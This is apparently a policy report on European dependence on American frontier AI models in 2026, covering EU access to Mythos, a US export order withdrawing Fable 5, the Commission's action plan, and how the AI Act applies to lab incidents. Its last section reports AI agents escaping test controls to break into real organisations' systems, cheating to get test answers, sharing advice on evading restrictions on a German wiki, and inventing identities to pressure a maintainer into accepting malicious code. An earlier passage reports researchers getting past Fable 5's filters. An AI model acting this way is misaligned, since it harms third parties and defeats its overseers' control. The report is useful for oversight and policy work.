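The need for American government consent is well documented for the summer. Schaefer reported in May that the White House opposed giving the model to more organisations, and the export order then cut off all foreign users. Business Standard reported that foreign access to Mythos remained unresolved even after Washington eased its restrictions. Those restrictions can explain much of the wait between mid-June and September. They do not explain the lack of access in April, when UK AISI, also a foreign body, already had the model. The White House's reported opposition also did not stop Anthropic from making its offer to ENISA at the end of May.

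Security arrangements are the best-documented cause of the delay in early June. A source close to the talks said that the EU's priority was to agree on a framework for secure access, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The EU had to work out these arrangements while it waited, whereas an institute that already tests unreleased models has settled them in advance.

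UK AISI probably got its head start from its technical staff and earlier relationships, but the evidence for this is circumstantial. The institute had more than 100 technical staff and £100 million in public funding, and had tested at least 16 models, three of them before their public launch. Farrell (2026) explained in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that it can pay specialists double a normal civil service salary. The AI Office, by contrast, had struggled to hire. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, gave Schaefer an outsider's interpretation. He said Anthropic may have wanted only the best outside testers, to limit leaks and bureaucracy, and that the AI Office was "an unknown quantity" by comparison.

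Staff and reputation do not fully explain who got access. OpenAI gave its models to the same EU institutions when they had the same staff, and UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 despite its reputation. Britain had no law entitling it to test a model, so its access depended on what the developer, and later perhaps Washington, would allow.

The Commission's power to demand access to a model did not take effect until 2 August, and it was uncertain whether the AI Act covered Mythos at all. Laura Caroli, who had helped to draft the Act, argued that Anthropic had no binding duties because it had not put the model on the European market. Farrell disagreed, since the Act applies from the earliest stage of training to models that a company plans to sell in the EU. EU guidelines also treat a company's internal use of a model as a market release if that use is essential to a service it provides in the Union.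 By the summer Caroli's objection was weaker because Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, was back on broad release.

It is unclear whether the AI Act helped ENISA get access to Mythos. Access came five weeks after the Commission gained its powers under the Act, and the Commission had said in May that it would ensure access after August "if needed". But it has not said whether this threat had any effect, and the easing of American restrictions that summer would have been enough to unblock an offer that Anthropic had already made. The arrangement was also voluntary. ENISA is a cybersecurity adviser, and the power to test a model for compliance with the Act belongs to the Commission, so ENISA's tests of how useful Mythos is for defence are not the first use of that power.

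### Guidance written without the model

European authorities issued advice without waiting for access to the model. On 21 April CERT-EU, the emergency response team for the EU's own institutions, warned that the newest models can link separate flaws into a working attack, which once took deep specialist knowledge. The Dutch cybersecurity centre told organisations to treat this as a lasting structural change. Ireland's centre advised them to review what equipment they own, install security updates promptly and look for components that no longer receive support. Belgium's centre pointed out that the EU is particularly exposed because it has many small firms in closely connected supply chains.

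ENISA (2026) began drafting its own guidance on 4 May and published it in July, about three months after the announcement. It expected open-weight models to reach similar capability within 9 to 12 months, whereas CEPS estimates six months for open models in general. It also noted that experts using existing models could get comparable results.

If so, access to Mythos was less useful than the politicians who demanded it thought. Hans de Vries, formerly of ENISA's management board, similarly told the Parliament's hearing that companies were already repairing their software with weaker models, and that the new ones would bring a few painful years rather than "doomsday". Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, told the same hearing that the EU should not neglect the basics. Six of the 27 member states had still not passed national versions of NIS2, the EU's main law on the security of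 critical networks.

ENISA's evidence about repairs strengthens this argument. One company told the agency that it had registered about 80 flaws in the first quarter of 2025 and nearly 500 in the first quarter of 2026. When it began to use frontier AI tools, the figure rose to about 500 a day. This is a single unnamed company, but the difficulty is general, because someone has to check each report, write a repair, make sure it breaks nothing else and install it. An organisation that is already behind on its repairs gains little from a model that finds more flaws. ENISA therefore advised moving resources from finding flaws to deciding which to fix first, and warned that it might lack the capacity to handle a large wave of them.

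Financial authorities put more weight on access. The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for dangers to the whole EU financial system, adopted a formal warning on 25 June. The board's *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) explains that if too many critical repairs arrived at once, banks would have to either install them slowly and stay exposed, or skip some testing and risk breaking their own systems. The board expected attackers to gain more than defenders in the short to medium term. It called for measures to give the EU and its member states timely access to new models, and warned that access for only some institutions or countries would split the single market in finance.

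The board's argument holds even if the main constraint is repairing flaws rather than finding them. To decide what to repair, a bank needs to know which flaws an attacker would find first, and it can learn this by testing its systems with the best model. Access is therefore most useful to organisations that can act on the results, such as large banks.

On 7 July the European Central Bank told the chief executives of the banks it directly supervises to submit action plans by 31 October covering faster repairs, better monitoring and checks on suppliers (Buch, 2026, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*). To free up staff, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027. In August the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets told financial firms to set up structures "without delay" to monitor the risk of AI-assisted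 incidents, according to the law firm Linklaters.

Buch's letter listed 13 pieces of international guidance at the end. Five were British and two came from EU bodies, one of them a draft that ENISA had written in March, before Anthropic announced Mythos. Banks in the euro area were therefore receiving British work on the new models two months before ENISA could run a test. UK AISI published its main findings openly, which made the EU's lack of its own tests less of a problem. But the EU could not choose what UK AISI tested, ask for details that it left out, or count on it having access to the next version.

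### The crisis bodies

In the EU, a network called EU-CyCLONe links the national authorities that manage large cyber crises, and a parallel network links the national technical teams that respond to incidents. When a crisis needs political decisions, member states' governments can use the Council's integrated political crisis response (IPCR). According to the Cyber Blueprint, the EU's plan for managing such crises, the government that holds the Council's rotating presidency decides whether to activate the IPCR.

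Little is public about EU-CyCLONe's response to Mythos. ENISA shared its draft guidance with the network on 8 May, and the network sent comments in May and June. The authorities may have shared more information in private, as such networks normally do.

The Council did not activate IPCR for AI or any cyber threat in 2026, judging by the list in the Council of the EU's *The integrated political crisis response (IPCR)* as it stood in early October. In its full mode, IPCR covered Ukraine, the Middle East and migration. In its lighter monitoring mode, governments only share information on a common web platform. Cyprus, which then held the presidency, opened monitoring of an Ebola outbreak on 1 June, the day Bloomberg reported Anthropic's offer to ENISA.

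Although IPCR exists for crises already under way, the Council has also used it in advance, so it could have used it for Mythos, which was a warning of attacks to come. In April 2024 Belgium, which held the Council presidency, activated the information-sharing mode over foreign interference in the European elections that June, after EU leaders had called for cooperation on disinformation, including through AI. Monitoring Mythos would have been a smaller step, and it would have given 27 governments, most of which had no contact with Anthropic, a single place to pool what the BSI, the Commission and others were learning from it.

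ENISA found in November that the EU still lacked a shared, complete and timely picture of a crisis, according to the Greek news site Infocom. The finding, from the agency's biennial report on cybersecurity across the Union, concerns cyber crises in general. ENISA's director, Juhan Lepassaar, cited recent incidents in cooling systems to illustrate the need for faster information. The member states scored 71.53 out of 100 overall, but their incident response teams scored only 54.76. The number of countries with a national policy for reporting software flaws privately to those who can fix them had risen from 7 to 17 since 2024, but ten still had none while AI was multiplying the flaws to report.

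### Weaknesses in cryptography

Late in 2026 a similar problem arose with encryption, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, messages and state secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government that their research had found weaknesses in cryptography. In early December, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, America's signals intelligence service, had asked both companies to pause this research. The agency had also asked them to limit further work to a small team coordinating with it, the newspaper reported. The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December did not announce a pause. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the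 findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

It is unclear whether the companies or Washington also told any European authority. This matters more for a weakness in cryptography than for an ordinary software flaw, because a developer can often repair one program within days, but everyone who uses a broken encryption method has to replace it, which can take years. For that reason, Buch told banks in July that the move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers had to start immediately, and promised a separate letter on the subject. That advice concerned a danger from future quantum hardware and came months before the companies' disclosures became public.

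The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If Goldwasser is right, a European government that learns of a weakness only when it becomes public will start replacing its encryption just as attackers start to exploit the weakness.

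## The American export order of June 2026

In the spring of 2026, European governments were asking Anthropic for access to a model that few people had. Then in June, the American government cut off another model, which Europeans were already using. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that Washington had never used export controls to stop people from using an AI model.

### From release to recall in three days

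Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that block many cybersecurity requests, including some harmless ones. Mythos 5, its less restricted version, went only to a few Glasswing partners. Before the launch, American officials and UK AISI helped look for ways around Fable 5's filters. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the US government then approved the release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

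At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. The company had to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Within hours it had switched off both models for every customer worldwide. Its other models kept working.

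The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way past Fable 5's filters. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company tested eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and that all of them could write the same code.

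David Sacks, until recently the White House's adviser on AI, thought the finding was much more serious. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said it amounted to a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the report down. But according to Christakis in *The Anthropic episode*, The New York Times later reported that some of the officials involved had come to see the report as misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same abilities.

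The US government eased the order in stages. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted more than 100 American companies and institutions from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*. On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

| Dates in 2026 | Users in the United States | Users in Europe |
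|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Fable 5 on general sale; Mythos 5 for a few partners | Fable 5 on general sale; ENISA still negotiating for Mythos |
| 12–26 June | Neither model | Neither model |
| 26–30 June | Mythos 5 for approved organisations | Neither model |
| From 1 July | Fable 5 for everyone; Mythos 5 for approved organisations | Fable 5 for everyone; ENISA testing Mythos 5 by 10 September |

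Before Fable 5 came back, Anthropic added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. European customers therefore got a slightly more restrictive product, after negotiations in which no European government took part.

### Why American users lost access too

The order left Americans free to use both models. But it covered everyone who was neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, even a French engineer working in Texas, so Anthropic could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses. The order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it blocked all users.

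The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often sent such letters to stop sales of chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this one unprecedented in breadth because it covered foreign nationals of every country.

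Lawyers doubted that using a model counts as an export. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. That clearly covers handing over a model's parameters. But a customer who only types questions and reads answers never sees the parameters, and the department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore finds the order's legal basis "novel and uncertain". Rozenshtein thought that basis plausible on its face. But he noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it.

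A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The quality of the legal argument hardly mattered for European users, because Anthropic obeyed the letter the day it arrived and a court case takes longer than 19 days.

### What European users lost

Hospitals, companies and researchers suddenly lost Fable 5, as Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). But the model had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) judged the short-term harm limited because most work in the European economy did not need the best model, GPT-5.5 could do much of what Fable 5 did, and open models remained available.

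AI Frontiers made an exception for cyberdefence. Fable 5's filters blocked many requests to look for security flaws, even from defenders, so a bank lost little defensive capability when it lost access. Mythos 5 was the useful model for that work, but few if any Europeans had it. The greater harm was delay, because the order interrupted ENISA's talks about access.

A similar order would do more harm once Europe depends more on American models. AI Frontiers noted that European governments had not yet built these models deeply into public administration or critical infrastructure, as they had with American cloud services. The June order also did not cover Anthropic's older models. The same type of letter could remove every Anthropic model from a country whose hospitals and tax offices ran on them, which would be far more disruptive.

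The fallback was also less independent of the US government than it looked in June. On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, the successor to the model that AI Frontiers had named as an alternative. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained about "the government picking the customers", Fatimah reported. The administration approved a broad release on about 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. GPT-5.5 remained on sale throughout, so Europeans lost nothing they already had. But if a European company had moved from Anthropic to OpenAI as a safeguard, the US government would still have decided when it could upgrade.

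### The official response in Europe

On Sunday 14 June Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson, said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". He added that the Commission was looking at the practical consequences for European users, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*. Regnier accepted that the new models raised serious security concerns, and asked only that partners not be treated worse than Americans. At that point nobody could use the models, so partners were not being treated worse in practice. The complaint was much better founded from 26 June, when American organisations began to get Mythos 5 back and European ones did not.

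Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others could cut off the supply. The German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky proposed that the EU pool computing power with the UK and middle powers such as Canada. The Finnish MEP Aura Salla said that Europe was "better off without these models". AI Frontiers and Christakis rejected this as bad advice for defenders.

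Three days after the Commission's statement, the leaders of the G7 countries held a working lunch in Evian, France, with the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The executives asked for a US-led international coalition to set binding safety rules and organise structured access to advanced models, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Donald Trump attended, so European leaders could raise the order with the one person able to cancel it. The order stayed in force for another 13 days. According to Anthropic, the company's technical work with American officials persuaded Washington to lift it.

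On 14 July, two weeks after the order ended, the European Parliament's internal market committee questioned Anthropic. The committee had invited the company's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, but Anthropic sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that the Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak concluded that the company "doesn't care about Europe". Greenberg said Anthropic was working with the US government on a framework that would offer customers and foreign governments some predictability. Lutnick had made Anthropic withdraw the models against its wishes, so Greenberg could hardly promise more, and the committee had no way to summon Lutnick.

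### A switch against Europe, or a clumsy safety measure?

Many Europeans saw the order as the "kill switch" they had feared, a way for Washington to turn off technology that Europe depends on. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) developed this reading most fully, placing the order in a series with earlier cases. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American digital services after Washington sanctioned him in 2025. The council argued that the June order deliberately targeted people outside the United States, partly to stop Chinese developers from training their own models on Fable 5's answers.

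Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argued that the order was a contested safety measure and that it targeted foreigners because export control was the only law available. By his account, the president's emergency economic powers require a declared emergency over a threat from abroad and do not cover informational materials. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct what companies produce, but is poorly suited to recalling a product. No American agency can recall AI software as the drug regulator can recall a medicine. Export control could take effect the same evening, but it governs what foreigners receive and gives no obvious basis for stopping an American from using an American model at home.

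The events before the letter favour Christakis. According to Politico's account, which he cites, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, for Americans as well, and Sacks's version agrees. A government that wanted to deprive Europe would have had no reason to ask for that. The letter gave a different ground, the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. The rule it cited covers such services in a defined set of countries, and Lutnick did not explain why it should apply to a French hospital. American lawmakers asked him for the factual basis on 18 June, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo. Officials seem to have chosen a rule that would work quickly. Lutnick's letter is weak support for the council's theory about Chinese copying, especially as the council noted that Fable 5 already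 restricted such attempts.

The partial restoration is harder for Christakis to explain. By 26 June the department was choosing which organisations to exempt, and nothing in the law required all of them to be American. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of approved organisations, according to the text in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A French engineer could therefore use Mythos 5 again at an approved American bank but not at a French one. The legal tool explains why the order applied to foreigners on 12 June, but not why allied defenders were still waiting in July. Europe came second when Washington had a free choice, although a government may reasonably protect its own power grids first, and there is no public evidence that officials considered a European application and refused it.

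Others suspected that Washington was punishing Anthropic, which had refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict similarly capable models from other companies, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order. The limits on GPT-5.6 weaken this explanation, though they came after two weeks of criticism that officials had singled out Anthropic.

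In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told a congressional committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter. The letter did not need their review. The State Department, which handles relations with allies, normally has a say in export licences but not in "is informed" letters. Kessler added that AI companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate with the government before releasing a model (S&P Global, 2026). His warning was for American companies, but Europeans would lose access too if he carried it out.

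The evidence shows that Washington can cut Europe off without intending to, but it does not show an attack on Europe. A threat of trade retaliation may deter a government that is weighing the harm to Europe, but it does little to deter officials who act within hours without thinking about Europe. With them, a standing contact and an agreed exemption for allied defenders would achieve more. The German Marshall Fund's proposed transatlantic working group on frontier AI could provide such a contact, but it would need to be able to reach the Commerce Department even on a Friday evening.

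### The Commission's Action Plan

On 7 July, six days after Fable 5 returned, the Commission presented its Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence. The plan is a policy paper without legal force and contains nine "key actions". Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told reporters that no new legislation would accompany it, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. She wanted to enforce existing laws.

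The best-known action is a European Blueprint for structured access, which the European Commission and ENISA are to write by the end of 2026. It will advise developers on how to give European organisations access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. Under the plan, it should contain criteria for different kinds of applicant, such as national authorities, critical infrastructure operators and researchers, and the security conditions they must meet. It should also give developers a way to tell European bodies early about planned access programmes. The Commission states that the blueprint will put no new obligations on developers.

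The blueprint should also include contingency measures that the EU will take if a developer or a foreign government restricts or withdraws access. The plan gives no example of such a measure and limits them to AI with advanced cyber capabilities. That clearly covers Mythos 5 but may not cover a general product like Fable 5, the model that most Europeans lost. For general use, the Commission says only that it will "explore" using EU funds, including through joint procurement, in which several governments buy access together.

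The blueprint is due by the end of December 2026 and does not seem to have appeared by early that month. The Commission's page for the plan, *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), offers only the plan itself for download.

The EU action plan also includes an evaluation capacity, a body of European testers who would examine AI models for dangerous abilities, including in cybersecurity, and check whether developers' safeguards work. The Commission expects it to be operational in 2027 (*Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, press release, 2026). Most such testers now work outside the EU. American developers have preferred UK AISI because it has no regulatory power over them (Bertuzzi, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, 2026). The Commission has partly allowed for this, since the new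 testers will not certify compliance with the AI Act. But their work will support the AI Office, which can fine developers, so developers may still hesitate to show them unreleased models.

The plan includes €200 million for AI in cybersecurity, drawn from two existing research and digital programmes and to be spent by the end of the current EU budget in 2027. It also includes €100 million for investment in defence technology companies, part of which can go to AI and cybersecurity firms. Both sums are small compared with the estimate in the plan that European frontier AI would need "hundreds of billions" of euros, most of it private. There is a separate dispute over whether Europe should try to build frontier models at all.

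### What the plan would have changed in June

The blueprint would not have kept Mythos 5 or Fable 5 running. Anthropic had not chosen to cut Europeans off, and it could not have followed European guidance over an export order from its own government. The blueprint might have helped before or after the 19 days. In the spring, it could have shortened the talks over secure access for ENISA. On 26 June, a list of vetted European organisations that already met agreed security conditions would have given American officials specific organisations to add to their exemptions, if they were willing to do so.

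The contingency measures best fit what happened, but their value depends on details the Commission has yet to publish. Two days after the June order, Regnier could say only that the Commission was studying its effects. With a plan in place, officials might already have known which critical operators used the two models and which substitutes those operators had tested. They could have told the operators what to do that weekend and named one person to deal with the Commerce Department. This would have saved days of confusion, though no European hospital or bank is known to have suffered serious harm from the gap.

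Joint procurement would have helped only if governments had bought from several suppliers, because a contract with Anthropic alone would have failed when access to the model ended, however many countries had signed it. A clause requiring advance warning would not have helped much either, since Anthropic itself reportedly had about ninety minutes' notice.

In June the Commission could not judge whether the Amazon report revealed a serious danger, so it could not tell whether Washington had overreacted. If the danger had been real, European authorities would have wanted the model off the market too. A European testing body with access before the launch could have given them an independent answer, but it would not have prevented anyone from losing the model. UK AISI had tested Fable 5's filters before its release, and British users still lost access at the same moment as everyone else.

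By the end of 2026, ENISA and the Commission's research centre are also to build a secure platform where organisations can test AI tools on simulated networks. Participants must arrange and pay for their own access to the models, so they would have been unable to test Fable 5 or Mythos 5 there after 12 June.

Under one of the plan's nine key actions, the Commission and member states aim to let defenders run advanced models on the EU's own publicly funded supercomputers. This would have kept a service running, because an open model on those machines has no American supplier that Washington could order to switch it off. The model would have been weaker than Mythos 5, but perhaps good enough for much routine work. Anthropic's own tests found that Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws as Fable 5 in the Amazon report. The supercomputer action is the only one of the nine without a date.

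## AI agents that broke out of tests, and the EU AI Act

On 21 July 2026, three weeks after Fable 5 came back on sale, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company's computers during a test. Anthropic, UK AISI and a group of independent researchers reported similar incidents over the next seven weeks. European governments, which had wanted access to American models in the spring and in June, now wanted American companies to change how they tested models internally. The EU AI Act might apply to this internal testing, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it on 2 August.

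### Four incidents

| Incident | When (2026) | Models | Who noticed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents enter Hugging Face's systems | July | An unreleased OpenAI research model; GPT-5.6 Sol | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Models enter three other organisations | From April | Anthropic's Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model | Anthropic, in a review in late July |
| Agents take over a German wiki | From May | OpenAI agents | OpenAI, some weeks before outside researchers published it |
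| Agents target real people during UK AISI's tests | 25–28 July | Mythos 5; GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI |

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software when the models got past the controls that should have kept them off the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research network and of the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), although agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. The agents were trying to cheat by getting the answers to test problems, most of which no OpenAI model had ever solved.

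Hugging Face reported a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. OpenAI could have acted sooner, because one of its teams had noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission. But the managers who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how serious this was. This matters because EU law obliges developers to look for such risks in advance.

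OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had entered the real systems of one of three organisations. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that helped run the tests, the models had internet access but were told they did not. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour. That description is fair for much of what happened, since the models mostly believed the real systems were part of the exercise. It does not fit Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real and carried on. Anthropic's newest research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. The earliest incidents dated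 from April, and the two victims Anthropic had reached had not noticed them.

The German case did no known damage, but OpenAI was slower to disclose it. From May, its agents used DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, to swap answers to test questions and advice on evading the company's restrictions. They left about 18,000 messages, according to AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site*. Researchers from a group named Nightingale made the episode public on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day. OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks before the researchers' disclosure, people familiar with the matter told Reuters (Seetharaman and Satter, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*). The researchers soon found signs of similar behaviour on other websites, Fortune (2026) reported.

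The fourth incident happened at UK AISI, a British government body. It ran one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs agents acted against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented several online identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

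The testers had deliberately given these agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, so the agents did not break out of anything. Some of the agents had also received faulty instructions that made the task look impossible. Ten runs in 122 is therefore a poor guide to how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use. UK AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. The EU's planned team of testers will face the same choice between realistic tests and safe ones.

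In August, OpenAI disclosed that a mistake by Irregular had also connected OpenAI's agents to the internet (Cai, *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches*). On 18 September, Google announced that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

### How the AI Act reaches a foreign developer

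The AI Act covers foreign companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time as part of a business, whether free or paid. Before doing this, a developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it whom the authorities can contact. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in Europe, so the Act covers them.

The strictest duties apply to the Act's upper tier, models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm across the Union. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold of 10^25 calculations, or of learning that it will, but can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance because of its capabilities or number of users, and a panel of 60 independent scientists can alert it to candidates.

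Article 55 requires developers in this tier to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". It also requires them to assess and reduce risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes loss of control and cyber offence in the official list of risks.

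The EU's voluntary code of practice makes the vague phrase "without undue delay" more precise. Signatories have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral have signed the code. Meta has not (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*), so it has to prove in another way that it complies with the Act.

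The European Commission prefers to start with private "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. If talks are not enough, it can demand documents and information. If those do not settle the matter, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model through direct access, with help from outside experts. When an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict sales of the model in the EU, or to withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments during this process, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter.

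Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The 7% in some press reports is the limit for banned uses of AI. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving it incomplete or misleading answers, whatever the outcome of the main case.

Article 55 has applied to developers since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for another year. All four incidents in the table began during that year. Nobody has yet tested whether the Commission can fine a company for what it did then.

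### From private briefings to planned proceedings

Commission officials confirmed on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their first incidents before they told the public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Three days earlier, Brando Benifei, the Italian MEP who was one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, had complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog" (The Next Web, *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*). Both accounts can be true, because the companies have to report to the Commission but not to Parliament.

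The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). Regnier said the requests were mostly about safety and copyright (AFP, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). Developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect those models from security threats, whether they allow independent testing, and how they monitor models after release. Virkkunen said some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026).

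On 7 September Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report on the German wiki. He would not give the filing date, so it is unclear whether the company reported "without undue delay". It is also unclear which deadline applied, because the agents had stolen nothing and caused no measurable harm, and the episode fitted neither the code's five-day nor its fifteen-day category. According to Euronews (2026), OpenAI argued that neither it nor the wider AI community had "a clear standard for how to report misalignment", meaning behaviour that an AI's developers did not intend, and promised to publish a framework. OpenAI is a poor choice to fill this gap in the code alone, because it had kept the incident quiet.

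In another, clearer incident from May, OpenAI's models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI never submitted the report that the Act required. If so, the Commission already has evidence of a breach, at least on its own reading of the law.

Developers also cannot report incidents they have not noticed. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest incident, and found it only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. If a company knows about an incident but does not report it, employees can report violations in confidence through a tool the Commission has launched. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that some of OpenAI's investigators had met resistance when they tried to widen their inquiry. OpenAI denied that its lawyers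 had discouraged any investigation.

By October the Commission had begun to question OpenAI and Anthropic about their own incidents. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, Euronews reported on 14 October (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). On 9 October Virkkunen had told the scientific panel that the first requests to leading developers asked, among other things, whether their models ran in environments they could not break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had affected European companies and how the two developers had changed their risk assessments since. It sent two requests to each company and had their replies by 24 November, according to the French technology site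 KultureGeek (*L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, 2026).

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or in January if the decision slipped. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), that was still the official position on 6 December. Opening proceedings would not establish that either company had broken the law, and the Commission has not yet penalised any developer under these rules.

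If the Commission opens the cases in December, it will have done so more than four months after gaining its powers. Italy's Garante took ten days to act against ChatGPT, using a law that plainly applied. The Commission must also show that the AI Act covers what happened.

### Does the Act cover tests inside a laboratory?

Article 2(6) of the Act exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity before a model goes on the market or into service. The companies were testing or training their models when the incidents happened, so they can argue that the Commission has no case.

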